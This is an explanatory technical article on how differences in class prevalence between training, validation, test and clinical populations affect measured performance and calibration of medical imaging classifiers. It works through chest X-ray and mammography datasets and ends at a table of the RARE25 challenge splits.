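# Class prevalence in medical imaging splits: how it distorts measured performance and calibration, and how to detect and correct it

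## Splits, prevalence and the numbers used to judge a classifier

Class prevalence is the share of cases in a dataset or population that have a given condition. Developers of a diagnostic classifier, a program that sorts images into diseased and healthy, divide their data into training, validation and test splits. Prevalence often differs between these splits, and it can differ again in the deployment population, the patients on whom hospitals will use the model. A difference in class shares between two datasets is a prevalence shift. It can change some of the scores used to judge a classifier, but not others, even when the model, the scanners and the disease stay the same.

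### One classifier, two test sets

Suppose a classifier flags 90% of diseased cases and leaves 90% of healthy cases unflagged. A team runs it on 1,000 images, half of them from diseased patients:

| Prevalence 50% | Diseased | Healthy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| Not flagged | 50 | 450 | 500 |
| Total | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

The team then runs the same classifier, with the same settings, on another 1,000 images, ten of them from diseased patients:

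| Prevalence 1% | Diseased | Healthy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9 | 99 | 108 |
| Not flagged | 1 | 891 | 892 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

The share of flags that are correct falls from 90% (450 of 500) at 50% prevalence to 8.3% (9 of 108) at 1%. The error rate within each class is the same in both cases, but at 1% prevalence, a 10% error rate among 990 healthy people produces 99 false positives, compared with only 9 true positives.

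The columns of these tables give sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity, which machine learning calls recall, is the share of diseased cases flagged (450 of 500 in the first table and 9 of 10 in the second). Specificity is the share of healthy cases not flagged (450 of 500 and 891 of 990). Each is calculated within one class, so neither depends on the mix of classes. The rows give positive predictive value (PPV), or precision, which is the share of flagged cases that have the disease, and negative predictive value (NPV), which is the share of unflagged cases that are healthy. A row contains both classes, so its shares depend on how many of each there are. NPV rises from 0.90 to 0.999 between the two tables only because 99% of the second group are healthy.

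Bayes' rule gives the PPV at any prevalence. Write π for the prevalence. Among all cases, a share of sensitivity × π are diseased and flagged, and a share of (1 − specificity) × (1 − π) are healthy and flagged. PPV is the first share divided by the sum of both:

PPV = (sensitivity × π) / (sensitivity × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π))

With π = 0.01, the positive predictive value is 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.099) = 0.083. The rule is easier to remember in terms of odds. A flag multiplies the odds of disease by sensitivity / (1 − specificity), which here is 0.90 / 0.10 = 9. Odds of 1 to 1 become 9 to 1, and odds of 1 to 99 become 1 to 11. For this classifier, a flag is more likely to be right than wrong only where prevalence exceeds 10%.

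Other summary scores also change with prevalence. Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023) illustrate this in *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* with a classifier that has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90. Its Matthews correlation coefficient, a measure of how closely predicted and true classes agree, falls from 0.70 on balanced data to 0.56 when 10% of cases are diseased.

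Most classifiers assign each image a score, and someone chooses a decision threshold above which a case counts as positive. Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity but reduces specificity. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) covers all thresholds. It is the probability that a random diseased case scores higher than a random healthy one. The tables show only that the AUROC is between 0.81 and 0.99. If every diseased case is paired with every healthy one, the diseased case is above the threshold and the healthy one below it in 81% of pairs (0.90 × 0.90), so these pairs are in the right order. In 1% the order is reversed. In the remaining 18% both cases are on the same side of the threshold, and their order depends on the exact scores. These percentages are the same for the 250,000 pairs in the balanced set and the 9,900 pairs in the other, so prevalence does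 not affect the AUROC.

Calibration is agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. For simplicity, assume the classifier outputs only two probabilities, 0.90 for every flagged case and 0.10 for every unflagged one. On the balanced set, both match the observed frequencies exactly. On the 1% set, the observed frequencies are 0.083 and 0.001, and the predicted probabilities add up to about 186 diseased patients when there are ten. Both outputs are too high by a factor of 99 in the odds, an error the AUROC does not reflect.

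### What each split is for

*Data Set Terminology of Deep Learning in Medicine* (Walston, Seki and colleagues, 2024) traces the usual definitions of the training, validation and test sets to a 1996 book by the statistician Brian Ripley. Developers fit the classifier's parameters on the training set and tune it on the validation set, for example by choosing the number of hidden units in a neural network. They use the test set only to assess a fully specified classifier. In current practice, they also use the validation set to decide when to stop training, pick the threshold and calibrate the probabilities. Prevalence therefore affects the model's raw probabilities through the training set, the threshold and calibration through the validation set, and the published score through the test set.

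The word "validation" means tuning a model in machine learning but checking a finished model in medicine. Kim, Jang and colleagues (2020), in *Inconsistency in the use of the term “validation” in studies*, reviewed 201 papers on diagnosis from images and found that 118 (58.7%) used the word for tuning alone, 74 (36.8%) for testing alone and nine for both. Walston and colleagues cite a well-known 2016 paper on diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, that calls the machine-learning validation set the "tuning set" and the test set the "validation set". A team that later reproduced the work had to explain that it was switching back to the machine-learning names.

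The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses "validation" in the medical sense. Its draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), reserves the word for objective evidence that a device meets the requirements of its intended use, and asks manufacturers not to use it for tuning in their submissions. Taylor reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (October 2026) that the agency had made finalising the draft a top priority for fiscal 2027. Walston and colleagues prefer "training", "validation" and "test", accept "tuning" in place of "validation", and want every paper to define its terms. The ambiguity matters for prevalence. If a paper gives a prevalence of 50% in its validation set, that figure influenced the threshold if the set was used for tuning, and the reported PPV if it was used for testing.

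A test set can be internal, drawn from the same pool as the training data, or external, drawn from another time or place. A random internal split has the same prevalence as the pool, apart from chance variation, so it cannot show how the classifier would perform at a different prevalence. Kim and colleagues add that researchers mostly gather such pools retrospectively, which makes the pools prone to "unnatural prevalence".

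### Pure prevalence shift

The two tables rest on an assumption: sensitivity and specificity stayed at 0.90 when the prevalence changed. A formal definition makes the condition explicit. Let X be the image and Y the label, and let "tr" and "te" mark the training and test data. A pure prevalence shift is one in which

P_tr(Y) ≠ P_te(Y), while P_tr(X | Y) = P_te(X | Y).

Under label shift, two datasets have different proportions of diseased and healthy images, but the images within each class have the same distribution. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (Abdelsamea, Anyimadu and colleagues, 2026) gives the same two conditions. A classifier's scores within each class then also have the same distribution in both datasets, so sensitivity, specificity and AUROC stay the same apart from sampling noise. P(Y | X), the probability of disease given a particular image, changes.

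Published definitions of prevalence shift differ. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026), which describes a challenge on detecting early neoplasia in Barrett's oesophagus, uses the term for any change in the prior probability of disease between development and deployment, without requiring P(X | Y) to stay fixed. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2024) defines it with P(Y | X) held fixed instead of P(X | Y). This is probably a slip, since the paper's method for estimating the new prevalence reweights P(Y | X). If P(Y) changes and P(X | Y) does not, Bayes' rule implies that P(Y | X) must change wherever the classes overlap.

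### Other things that can change

Prevalence is one of several things that can differ between two sets of medical images. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2020) distinguishes five kinds of these differences, or shifts. It adds a third variable, Z, for the patient's real anatomy, which the image measures imperfectly.

| Shift | What changes | Direction of the task | Rough machine-learning name | Examples |
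|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population | P(Z) | image causes label | covariate shift | age, sex, ethnicity, habits |
| Annotation | P(Y given X) | image causes label | concept shift | labelling policy, annotators' experience |
| Prevalence | P(Y) | label causes image | target (label) shift | baseline prevalence, case–control balance |
| Manifestation | P(Z given Y) | label causes image | conditional shift | how the disease shows in the anatomy |
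| Acquisition | P(X given Z) | either | domain shift | scanner, resolution, protocol |

Where disease (Y) affects anatomy (Z) and anatomy determines the image (X), the joint distribution splits into three factors, P(Y) × P(Z | Y) × P(X | Z). A pure prevalence shift changes only the first. The second changes if the new patients have the disease at an earlier stage, and the third changes if the hospital buys a different scanner. Either of these alters P(X | Y), so the values of 0.90 may no longer hold. Abdelsamea and colleagues call both conditional shift. Castro and colleagues reasonably separate them, because image normalisation can often reduce the effect of a scanner, whereas a change in how the disease manifests itself cannot be corrected without strong assumptions about its form. Annotation shift may require relabelling some of the data.

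Correcting for the wrong type of shift can do harm. Roschewitz and colleagues note that lightly adjusting the model's outputs often corrects a prevalence shift, but may badly damage calibration when the images have changed instead. Harmonising the images does not correct a prevalence shift.

### When the assumption is reasonable

A fixed P(X | Y) is most plausible when the disease causes the appearance of the image. Castro and colleagues call such tasks anticausal, because the classifier infers a cause from its effect. They rely on a general principle of causal reasoning, that the frequency of a cause carries no information about how it produces its effects. Melanomas do not look different just because melanoma becomes more common in a region.

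The test for causal direction is whether editing the image beforehand could have changed the label. Editing a photograph of a skin lesion would not change a biopsy result, so predicting biopsy-proven melanoma is anticausal. It could well change a dermatologist's visual verdict of "benign", "suspicious" or "malignant", so predicting that verdict is causal. Segmentation is also causal, because an annotator draws the outlines on the image. In causal tasks, the annotator's rule, P(Y | X), stays stable. For example, if dermatologists call every lesion above a certain size suspicious and lesions in the population grow larger, more lesions will be called suspicious, and those lesions will be larger on average than before, so both P(Y) and P(X | Y) change.

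Many datasets fall in between. Labels taken from radiology reports seem to depend on the image, but the radiologist may also have relied on blood tests. An expert's reading that nearly always matches the biopsy might be treated as a proxy for the disease itself. Castro and colleagues accept that there may be no single right answer and ask researchers to state their assumptions. Godau and colleagues go further and require users to check the causal direction before applying their method for correcting prevalence shifts.

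How developers select cases matters as much as what the labels mean. If they select by label alone, for instance to balance the classes, each class remains a random sample of itself and only the prevalence changes. This holds whether the label causes the image or the image causes the label. Selecting by appearance also changes the mix of cases within each class. Doctors biopsy only lesions that look suspicious, so a biopsy-proven dataset lacks the plainly harmless moles, and its benign lesions look more like cancer than benign lesions generally do. Curators of benchmarks may select by both image and label, and correcting for that requires knowing how they chose.

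The definition also assumes that both datasets use the same classes. *Label-Space Mismatch Distorts Cross-Cohort Evaluation in Breast Cancer Molecular Subtyping* (2026) describes a case where they did not, because the target cohort's annotation standard had no category for one of the classes. The procedures tested in the paper for estimating prevalence and detecting the mismatch did not reveal the problem, and the correction had to come from the cohort's documentation.

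### The three gaps

Prevalence can shift between training and validation, between validation and testing, and between testing and clinical use. A shift between training and validation can look like overfitting or hide it, because validation accuracy depends on the class mix as well as on what the model has learned. A shift between validation and testing can make a sound model appear to generalise badly when the fault lies in a threshold or calibration fitted at another prevalence. *Evaluation Choices Shape Biomedical ML Claims* (Vangala, Peddi and colleagues, 2026) examines a popular set of children's chest radiographs whose official validation split has eight images per class, while 62.5% of the test images show pneumonia.

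Researchers rarely mention adjusting for any of this. Godau and colleagues looked at 53 papers that used data from their study and were published between January 2020 and early March 2023. Only one explicitly mentioned recalibration.

A PPV calculated correctly on the test set can be far higher than the PPV in the clinic, and clinicians may be slow to notice because new cases arrive without labels.

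## How the splits of a medical dataset come to have different prevalences

Dividing a large dataset at random gives splits with nearly equal prevalences. *A generalized deep learning model for multi-disease Chest X-Ray diagnostics* (Bajwa, Bajwa and colleagues, 2020) randomly assigned about 80,000 chest X-rays from a hospital in Islamabad to training (85%), validation (10%) and test (5%). Of the images labelled with atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, 85.1% went to training, 9.9% to validation and 5.0% to test. *Large Scale Automated Reading of Frontal and Lateral Chest X-Rays* (2018) divided a Boston hospital's X-rays by patient, so that nobody's images appeared in two splits, and confirmed that each disease category was about equally common in all three splits. Large differences in prevalence therefore usually have a specific cause. That cause also determines whether images of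 the same class are still alike across splits, which is the condition for a pure prevalence shift.

### Sampling for coverage

MIMIC-CXR-JPG is a public collection of 377,110 chest X-rays taken at the same Boston hospital between 2011 and 2016. According to *MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a large publicly available database of labeled chest radiographs* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2019), software extracted 14 labels from the radiologists' written reports, and a radiologist labelled 687 reports by hand to check the software. The team chose those 687 reports by stratified sampling, because a random sample would have contained few examples of the rarer findings. The test set contains all examinations of every patient with at least one hand-labelled report. The validation set contains 500 random patients, and the training set contains everyone else.

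At least one finding appears in 68.4% of training patients, 68.8% of validation patients and 98.3% of test patients (288 of 293). The corresponding shares of examinations are 76.5%, 77.1% and 89.1%, so the gap between training and test is 30 percentage points by patient but 13 by examination. Test patients have about 11 examinations each, compared with 3.4 in training, so each has more chances of having a finding.

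Sampling on a single label would have given a pure prevalence shift, but the team sampled on 14 labels. As a result, patients without pneumonia in the test set more often have another lung or heart problem, which is harder for a pneumonia detector to tell from pneumonia than a healthy chest is. A pure prevalence shift is therefore only a rough approximation for any one finding.

### Official split lists

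The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) released ChestX-ray14, a set of 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients, with a list that assigns each patient either to training and validation or to testing. Mao, Yao and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Generative Classifiers for Thoracic Disease Diagnosis with Chest X-ray Images*, give the number of images with each finding in both parts, from which the percentages follow:

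| Finding | Training and validation (86,524 images) | Test (25,596 images) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax (air between lung and chest wall) | 2,637 (3.0%) | 2,661 (10.4%) | 3.4 |
| Effusion (fluid around the lung) | 8,659 (10.0%) | 4,648 (18.2%) | 1.8 |
| Consolidation (air spaces filled with fluid or other material) | 2,852 (3.3%) | 1,815 (7.1%) | 2.2 |
| Any of the 14 findings | 36,024 (41.6%) | 15,684 (61.3%) | 1.5 |

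All 14 findings are more common in the test set, by factors from 1.2 for nodules to 3.4 for pneumothorax. Yao, Prosky and colleagues (2018) used the same list in *Weakly Supervised Medical Diagnosis and Localization from Multiple Resolutions* and report matching counts for these three findings. They set aside a quarter of the official training part for validation, and it received 698 of the 2,637 pneumothorax images, or 26%. Validation prevalence therefore stays close to training prevalence, and the increase appears only in the test set. A classifier with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.90 would have a PPV for pneumothorax of about 22% at the training prevalence and 51% at the test prevalence.

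The number of images per patient may partly explain the difference in prevalence. Test patients have 9.2 images each on average, against 3.1 for the others, and people who need repeated X-rays tend to be seriously ill. Yao and colleagues also note that all the images on which annotators drew boxes around the disease are in the test set. There are only 984 boxes, too few to account for the difference directly, but these patients' other images are in the test set too.

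A pure prevalence shift is unlikely here. The pneumothorax gap remains when patients are counted instead of images, with 3.9% of patients affected in the training part and 14.4% in the test part. But affected patients also have more pneumothorax images each in the test part, 6.6 on average against 2.4 in the training part. The test set's positive images therefore come largely from long series of 404 patients. Many of the later images probably show a lung under treatment, with a drain in the chest.

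Researchers still use this test set. *Resolution scaling governs DINOv3 transfer performance in chest radiograph classification* (2025) reports a test set of exactly 25,596 images. Others make their own, as Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) did in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* Their test set has 21,834 ChestX-ray14 images, of which 940 (4.3%) show pneumothorax. Two papers can therefore report results for ChestX-ray14 on test sets whose pneumothorax prevalences differ by a factor of 2.4.

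### Relabelling by experts

CheXpert contains 224,316 chest X-rays from Stanford Hospital. As in MIMIC-CXR-JPG, software extracts the training labels from radiology reports. Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues (2019) designed the software to mark a finding as positive, negative or uncertain, because radiologists often write phrases such as "may represent mild edema". Anyone who trains a two-class model must then decide what to do with the uncertain labels. *CheXpert* compares several rules, including counting them as negative, leaving them out and counting them as positive.

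Unlike the training labels, the validation labels come from three radiologists, who read 234 X-rays from 200 randomly chosen patients. The majority vote set each label. The table gives the training prevalence under each rule, calculated from the published examination counts. It also gives the share of validation images that the radiologists marked as positive, based on counts from Bajwa and colleagues.

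| Finding | Training, uncertain = negative | Training, uncertain left out | Training, uncertain = positive | Validation, radiologists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 2.4% | 2.7% | 10.8% | 3.4% (8 images) |
| Atelectasis | 15.6% | 18.5% | 31.3% | 34.2% (80) |
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 12.3% | 12.7% | 15.8% | 29.1% (68) |
| Pleural effusion | 40.3% | 42.5% | 45.4% | 28.6% (67) |

For pneumonia, the choice of rule for uncertain labels alone changes the training prevalence by a factor of more than four. Teams may choose the rule for other reasons, such as a higher AUROC. Irvin and colleagues found that counting uncertain labels as positive gave the highest AUROC for atelectasis (0.858, against 0.818 when they left these labels out) but the lowest for consolidation (0.899 against 0.938). They tested on only 200 patients, and the confidence intervals overlap. A team that follows this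 result for atelectasis also doubles its training prevalence.

No rule for handling the uncertain cases makes the training and validation prevalences agree for every finding. Under any rule, the radiologists found an enlarged heart far more often than the labels taken from the reports, and effusion far less often. Chance does not plausibly explain this. At a prevalence of 12.3%, about 29 of 234 images should show an enlarged heart, give or take 5, but the radiologists marked 68. Since the validation patients are a random sample from the same hospital, most of the difference must come from the labelling, which Castro and colleagues call annotation shift. The same image can be positive under one labelling procedure and negative under the other, so the classes themselves have changed and this is not a pure prevalence shift. Leaving out the uncertain cases causes a further difference, because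 it removes borderline images from training but not from validation.

Eight pneumonia images are also too few for precise estimates. Each one changes the measured sensitivity by 12.5 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval for the prevalence runs from about 1.7% to 6.6%. Mustafa, Loh and colleagues (2021), in *Supervised Transfer Learning at Scale for Medical Imaging*, found comparisons between models on this validation set unreliable and divided the CheXpert training images into three new splits instead. This makes the labels consistent across splits, but it also means that all the labels come from reports.

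### Who or what supplies the label

Two experts labelling the same images can disagree with each other as much as experts disagree with software. For *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning* (Fytas, Selby and colleagues, July 2026), two consultant radiologists labelled 650 chest X-rays from Cambridge University Hospitals without seeing the reports or the patients' histories. One marked an enlarged heart in 153 images (23.5%) and the other in 21 (3.2%). Counting the images they called uncertain raises these figures to 29.7% and 8.9%, so different attitudes to doubtful cases do not explain the gap. After a senior radiologist settled the disagreements, the prevalence of enlarged hearts was 3.2%. For atelectasis, the first radiologist had the lower figure, 6.8% against 25.4%, and the final total again matched the second radiologist's.

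The same two radiologists also labelled the written reports and agreed closely there, with 2.9% and 2.6% positive for an enlarged heart. But the people who wrote the reports also knew the patient's history, which helps to decide whether a white patch on the lung is consolidation or should only be called an opacity. Of the positive consolidation labels taken from reports, 63% were not matched by a positive label in the final image labels. The positive class therefore contains different images depending on the label source, so a pure prevalence shift between the two sources is not plausible.

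Measured prevalence also depends on which section of the radiology report the labels come from. Fytas and colleagues had 735 examinations from the Boston collection labelled from the images and from each of two report sections. The two image readers found an enlarged heart in 3.7% and 1.2% of examinations. The share was 13.7% using the "impression" section, which summarises the radiologist's interpretation, and 25.6% using the "findings" section, which describes what is visible. The software behind CheXpert reads the impression. Johnson and colleagues also used the impression for MIMIC-CXR-JPG, and used the findings only where a report had no impression.

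Simple labelling software can inflate a prevalence further. In the Islamabad data, 21.6% of images are labelled pneumonia, compared with 1.2% in ChestX-ray14. Bajwa and colleagues assigned the label wherever a report contained a phrase such as "opacification" or "zone infiltrates", and their software did not recognise negation, so a sentence ruling a finding out could count as a positive. They had also used keywords to select the images from the archive. It is impossible to tell from these figures how much of the 21.6% reflects disease in the hospital's patients.

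### Collection by convenience

Researchers often include only the cases that have the annotations they need, and those annotations may be more common for diseased patients. Moffett, Barnett and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses*, tested a classifier that predicts whether the mass in a marked region of a mammogram is malignant. For the two test sets from outside institutions, they accepted only images with a marked mass, a biopsy result and a label describing the mass's edge. Malignant cases made up 36 of 78 (46%) in the test set from Duke University, where the model was developed, 27 of 103 (26%) in the set from Emory University, and 447 of 449 (99.6%) in the set from iCAD, a company that makes detection software. iCAD had prepared its data for cancer detection and had outlined almost no benign masses, so the requirement for a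 marked mass excluded nearly all of them.

Moffett and colleagues judged all five kinds of shift distinguished by Castro and colleagues to be relevant. Emory's patients were younger than Duke's and iCAD's were older, the mix of scanner manufacturers differed, and radiologists at Emory drew looser boxes around the masses. With a threshold set on the Duke data, the classifier correctly left 24 of 42 benign cases unflagged at Duke (57%) but only 11 of 76 at Emory (14%), while its sensitivity rose from 83% to 96%. Sampling noise cannot explain so large a fall in specificity, so the shift is not purely one of prevalence. The iCAD set has only two benign masses, so its measured specificity can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, which is too coarse to be useful.

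A restriction that looks purely technical can have a similar effect. Chapagai and colleagues compared 720 radiologist-labelled images from CheXpert with 3,000 from VinDr-CXR, a collection from two hospitals in Hanoi. VinDr-CXR includes only images taken with the beam passing from back to front, usually with the patient standing. Of the CheXpert images with a recorded direction, 84% were taken from front to back, as is common for patients too ill to stand. Fluid in the lungs (oedema) appears in 121 of the CheXpert images (17%) and none of the VinDr-CXR images. An enlarged heart appears in 31% of the CheXpert images and 10% of the VinDr-CXR images. Front-to-back images also make the heart look bigger, so the two sets differ in appearance as well as in patients and prevalence.

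### Enriched and class-balanced test sets

Few people screened for cancer have it, so a test set with the same prevalence must be very large to contain enough positive cases. Mustafa and colleagues had such a set from UK breast screening, with 1,003 positive cases among 49,936 (2.0%). Their US test set was enriched because it combined all 1,511 women at a Chicago hospital who had a biopsy during the study period with a random sample of women who had none. Of the 3,097 women in total, 686 (22%) received a cancer diagnosis within 27 months of imaging.

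The hospital's records determined who had a biopsy, but women without cancer also have biopsies. Among the 2,411 women without a cancer diagnosis, 825 (34%) had had one, usually because something looked suspicious. In ordinary screening that share is much smaller. The healthy class in the US set is therefore harder to classify than the one in the clinic, and the specificity measured on it is probably too low. Selecting all the women with cancer and a random sample of those without it would have come much closer to a pure prevalence shift.

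The same condition applies to class-balanced test sets, in which half the cases are diseased. If curators prefer textbook examples, or match each cancer with a benign lesion that resembles it, sensitivity and specificity change along with the prevalence. A balanced set can also still be small, as in the children's pneumonia dataset, which has eight validation images per class.

### Balanced training batches

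Developers may also change the prevalence during training without changing the dataset. Neural networks learn from small batches of images, and when a disease is rare, most batches contain hardly any diseased cases. In the UK screening data of Mustafa and colleagues, 7,571 of 60,723 training cases (12.5%) were positive. The team sampled these more often so that the network saw roughly as many positive as negative cases. Prevalence was 2.0% in both the validation and test sets, so cancer was about 25 times as common in the cases the network learned from as in those used to tune and test it.

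Weighting has much the same effect as resampling. Mao and colleagues left their batches unchanged but multiplied the penalty for errors on positive labels, so that positive and negative labels counted equally in total. They calculated the weights over all 14 findings together. In the official training and validation part of ChestX-ray14, 4.5% of all labels are positive, so a positive label weighs about 21 times as much as a negative one. This in effect multiplies the odds of each finding by 21, which raises the prevalence the network is fitted to from 3.0% to about 40% for pneumothorax and from 10.0% to about 70% for effusion.

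Of all the causes, random resampling comes closest to a pure prevalence shift. It repeats some images but keeps the mix within each class the same, and the developers know the factor by which they changed the odds. This does not apply to any difference that already existed between the training set and the other splits, such as the one between 12.5% and 2.0% in the UK data.

### Chance in small splits

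A random split of n independent cases from a pool with prevalence π contains nπ positives on average, with a standard deviation of √(nπ(1 − π)). Relative to the average, this variation is largest for rare findings. For example, only 134 patients in ChestX-ray14 have a hernia. A random tenth of the patients would include about 13 of them, and anything from 7 to 20 would be unremarkable.

Repeated images of the same patient make prevalence vary more between splits. If each patient contributes m images and the labels of two images from one patient have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the measured prevalence grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With nine images per patient and a correlation of 0.5, that factor is 5, so the prevalence measured on 1,000 images varies about as much as it would on 200 independent ones.

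Random splitting causes only modest differences in prevalence when the dataset is large. Chapagai and colleagues tried 50 random splits of ChestX-ray14 by patient, and the differences in prevalence between the two parts, summed over the 14 findings, ranged from 0.0094 to 0.0296. In the official split, they add up to about 0.43. Random splitting produces a pure prevalence shift on average, but when there are few positive cases, they can also be unusually easy or difficult by chance.

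### The figures side by side

The rows count different things (patients, examinations, images or masses), so percentages are comparable within a row only.

| Cause | Data and condition | Prevalence | Pure prevalence shift? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling for coverage | MIMIC-CXR-JPG, patients with any finding | Training 68.4%, validation 68.8%, test 98.3% | Roughly, at best |
| Official split list | ChestX-ray14, pneumothorax | Training and validation 3.0%, test 10.4% | Unlikely |
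| Rule for uncertain labels | CheXpert training set, pneumonia | 2.4% to 10.8% | No |
| Relabelling by experts | CheXpert, enlarged heart | Training 12.3% to 15.8%, validation 29.1% | No |
| Choice of annotator | Cambridge X-rays, enlarged heart | 3.2% and 23.5% | No |
| Collection by convenience | Breast masses, malignant | Emory 26%, Duke 46%, iCAD 99.6% | No |
| Enriched test set | Mammograms, cancer | UK screening 2.0%, US enriched 22% | Only if selection depends on the label alone |
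| Balanced batches | UK mammograms, cancer | Batches about 50%, training set 12.5%, test 2.0% | Yes, for the resampling itself |
| Chance | ChestX-ray14, patients with hernia in a random tenth | About 13 expected, 7 to 20 unremarkable | Yes, on average |

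## Which performance scores change with prevalence, and what each conceals

Any score that combines diseased and healthy cases can change when only prevalence changes. Some of the scores that change most have a reputation for handling imbalanced data well.

### Scores as functions of prevalence

Write Se for sensitivity, Sp for specificity and π for prevalence. The share of all cases that a classifier flags is

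q = Se × π + (1 − Sp) × (1 − π)

Four common scores follow from these quantities:

- Accuracy, the share of all cases classified correctly: Se × π + Sp × (1 − π)
- PPV: Se × π / q
- F1, the harmonic mean of PPV and sensitivity: 2 × Se × π / (π + q)
- Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC): (Se + Sp − 1) × √(π(1 − π) / (q(1 − q)))

The AUPRC, the area under the curve of precision (PPV) against recall (sensitivity), covers all thresholds, so one pair of Se and Sp does not determine it. One way to calculate it is to set the threshold at the score of each diseased case in turn, work out the PPV there, and average the results. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, write the two areas in a form that makes them easy to compare:

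AUROC = 1 − mean of FPR(t)

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − π) × mean of [FPR(t) / q(t)]

Both formulas average over thresholds t set at the scores of the diseased cases. FPR(t), the false-positive rate, is the share of healthy cases above the threshold, and q(t) is the share of all cases above it. Only the second formula depends on prevalence, which appears explicitly and also affects q(t).

The table applies the formulas to the example classifier of Godau and colleagues, which has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90. The two areas depend on the whole curve, so their values are based on the assumption that scores in each class are normally distributed with the same spread.

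| Score | Prevalence 50% | 10% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| PPV | 0.89 | 0.47 | 0.07 |
| F1 | 0.84 | 0.59 | 0.14 |
| MCC | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.23 |
| AUPRC | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.32 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Positive likelihood ratio | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Negative likelihood ratio | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| AUROC | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| False alarms per diseased case found | 0.1 | 1.1 | 12 |

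Accuracy rises slightly as the disease becomes rarer, because it gets closer to the specificity. A program that never flags anyone would have an accuracy of 0.50, 0.90 and 0.99 in the three columns, so it beats this classifier in the last two.

The MCC falls by two thirds. Klontzas, Groot Lipman and colleagues (2025) recommend it as a robust measure for imbalanced data in *ESR Essentials*, a guide for radiologists from the European Society of Medical Imaging Informatics. It is robust in that a program cannot get a high MCC by ignoring the rare class, but MCCs from different test sets are still not comparable. The guide also mentions that studies submitted for regulatory approval commonly have a prevalence of about 50%, where every score in the upper half of the table except accuracy looks best.

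Godau and colleagues measured how scores change with prevalence on 30 public medical imaging tasks. They tested each model on a class-balanced set and then on sets in which the largest class was up to ten times the size of the smallest. Scores differed from their balanced-set values by as much as 0.41 for accuracy, 0.46 for F1 and 0.32 for the MCC, counting models with and without recalibration. Balanced accuracy and AUROC stayed reliable.

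### A better score from a worse model

Because these scores depend on prevalence as well as on the model, they can rise when the model gets worse. *Mind your prevalence!* (Guesné, Hanser and colleagues, 2024) constructs an example with two test sets, one with a prevalence of 60% and the other 90%. Sensitivity and specificity are both lower on the external set than on the internal one, but accuracy, PPV and the MCC are all higher. The paper is about predicting the biological effects of chemicals, but the arithmetic is the same for images. At 10% prevalence, the classifier in the table has an MCC of 0.56 and an F1 of 0.59. A classifier with a lower sensitivity (0.75) and a lower specificity (0.85) scores higher on balanced data, with an MCC of 0.60 and an F1 of 0.79.

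Guesné and colleagues point out that balanced accuracy is the accuracy a classifier would have at 50% prevalence. They extend the idea to other scores. Setting the prevalence π to 0.5 in the MCC formula, for example, gives a "balanced MCC" that can be compared between test sets. Expected cost, which Godau and colleagues favour, instead uses the prevalence of the deployment population.

### What keeps the stable scores stable

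Several scores depend only on sensitivity (Se) and specificity (Sp), so they change with prevalence only if those two do. Balanced accuracy is (Se + Sp) / 2. The positive likelihood ratio, Se / (1 − Sp), is the factor by which a flag multiplies the odds of disease, and the negative likelihood ratio, (1 − Se) / Sp, is the factor when there is no flag. The AUROC combines sensitivity and specificity across all thresholds.

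Besides a pure prevalence shift, this requires correct labels and, for every score except the AUROC, an unchanged threshold. *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* (Foody, 2023) shows that with an imperfect reference standard, even the apparent recall, specificity and likelihood ratios depend on prevalence. Suppose annotators wrongly label 2% of healthy images as diseased, and their errors are independent of the classifier's. At 50% prevalence, almost all the images labelled diseased are diseased, and the classifier in the table has an apparent sensitivity of 0.79. At 1% prevalence, there are about twice as many mislabelled healthy images as diseased ones. The classifier correctly leaves most of them unflagged, but each counts as a miss, so the apparent sensitivity drops to 0.33. Given how much labels vary between annotators and report sections, a fall in sensitivity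 on a low-prevalence test set may come from the labels.

The stable scores also don't reflect the ratio of false alarms to patients found, which matters to a clinic. The classifier in the table has a balanced accuracy of 0.85 and an AUROC of 0.93 whether it produces one false alarm for every eight patients found or twelve false alarms for every patient found.

### The RARE25 challenge

Barrett's oesophagus is a change in the lining of the lower oesophagus that chronic reflux can cause and that raises the risk of cancer. Patients have regular endoscopies so that doctors can find neoplasia (here, early cancer or the abnormal tissue that precedes it) while they can still remove it through the endoscope. Well under 1% of patients without this abnormal tissue develop cancer in a given year. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* describes RARE25, a 2025 challenge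 to detect neoplasia in still images. Eleven teams from seven countries completed the final test.

| Set | Images without neoplasia | Images with neoplasia | Prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training (public) | 2,937 | 158 | 5.1% |
| Validation (private) | 1,040 | 103 | 9.0% |
| Test (private) | 23,176 | 3,232 | 12.2% |
| Each bootstrap sample of the test set | 23,176 | about 232 | 1.0% |

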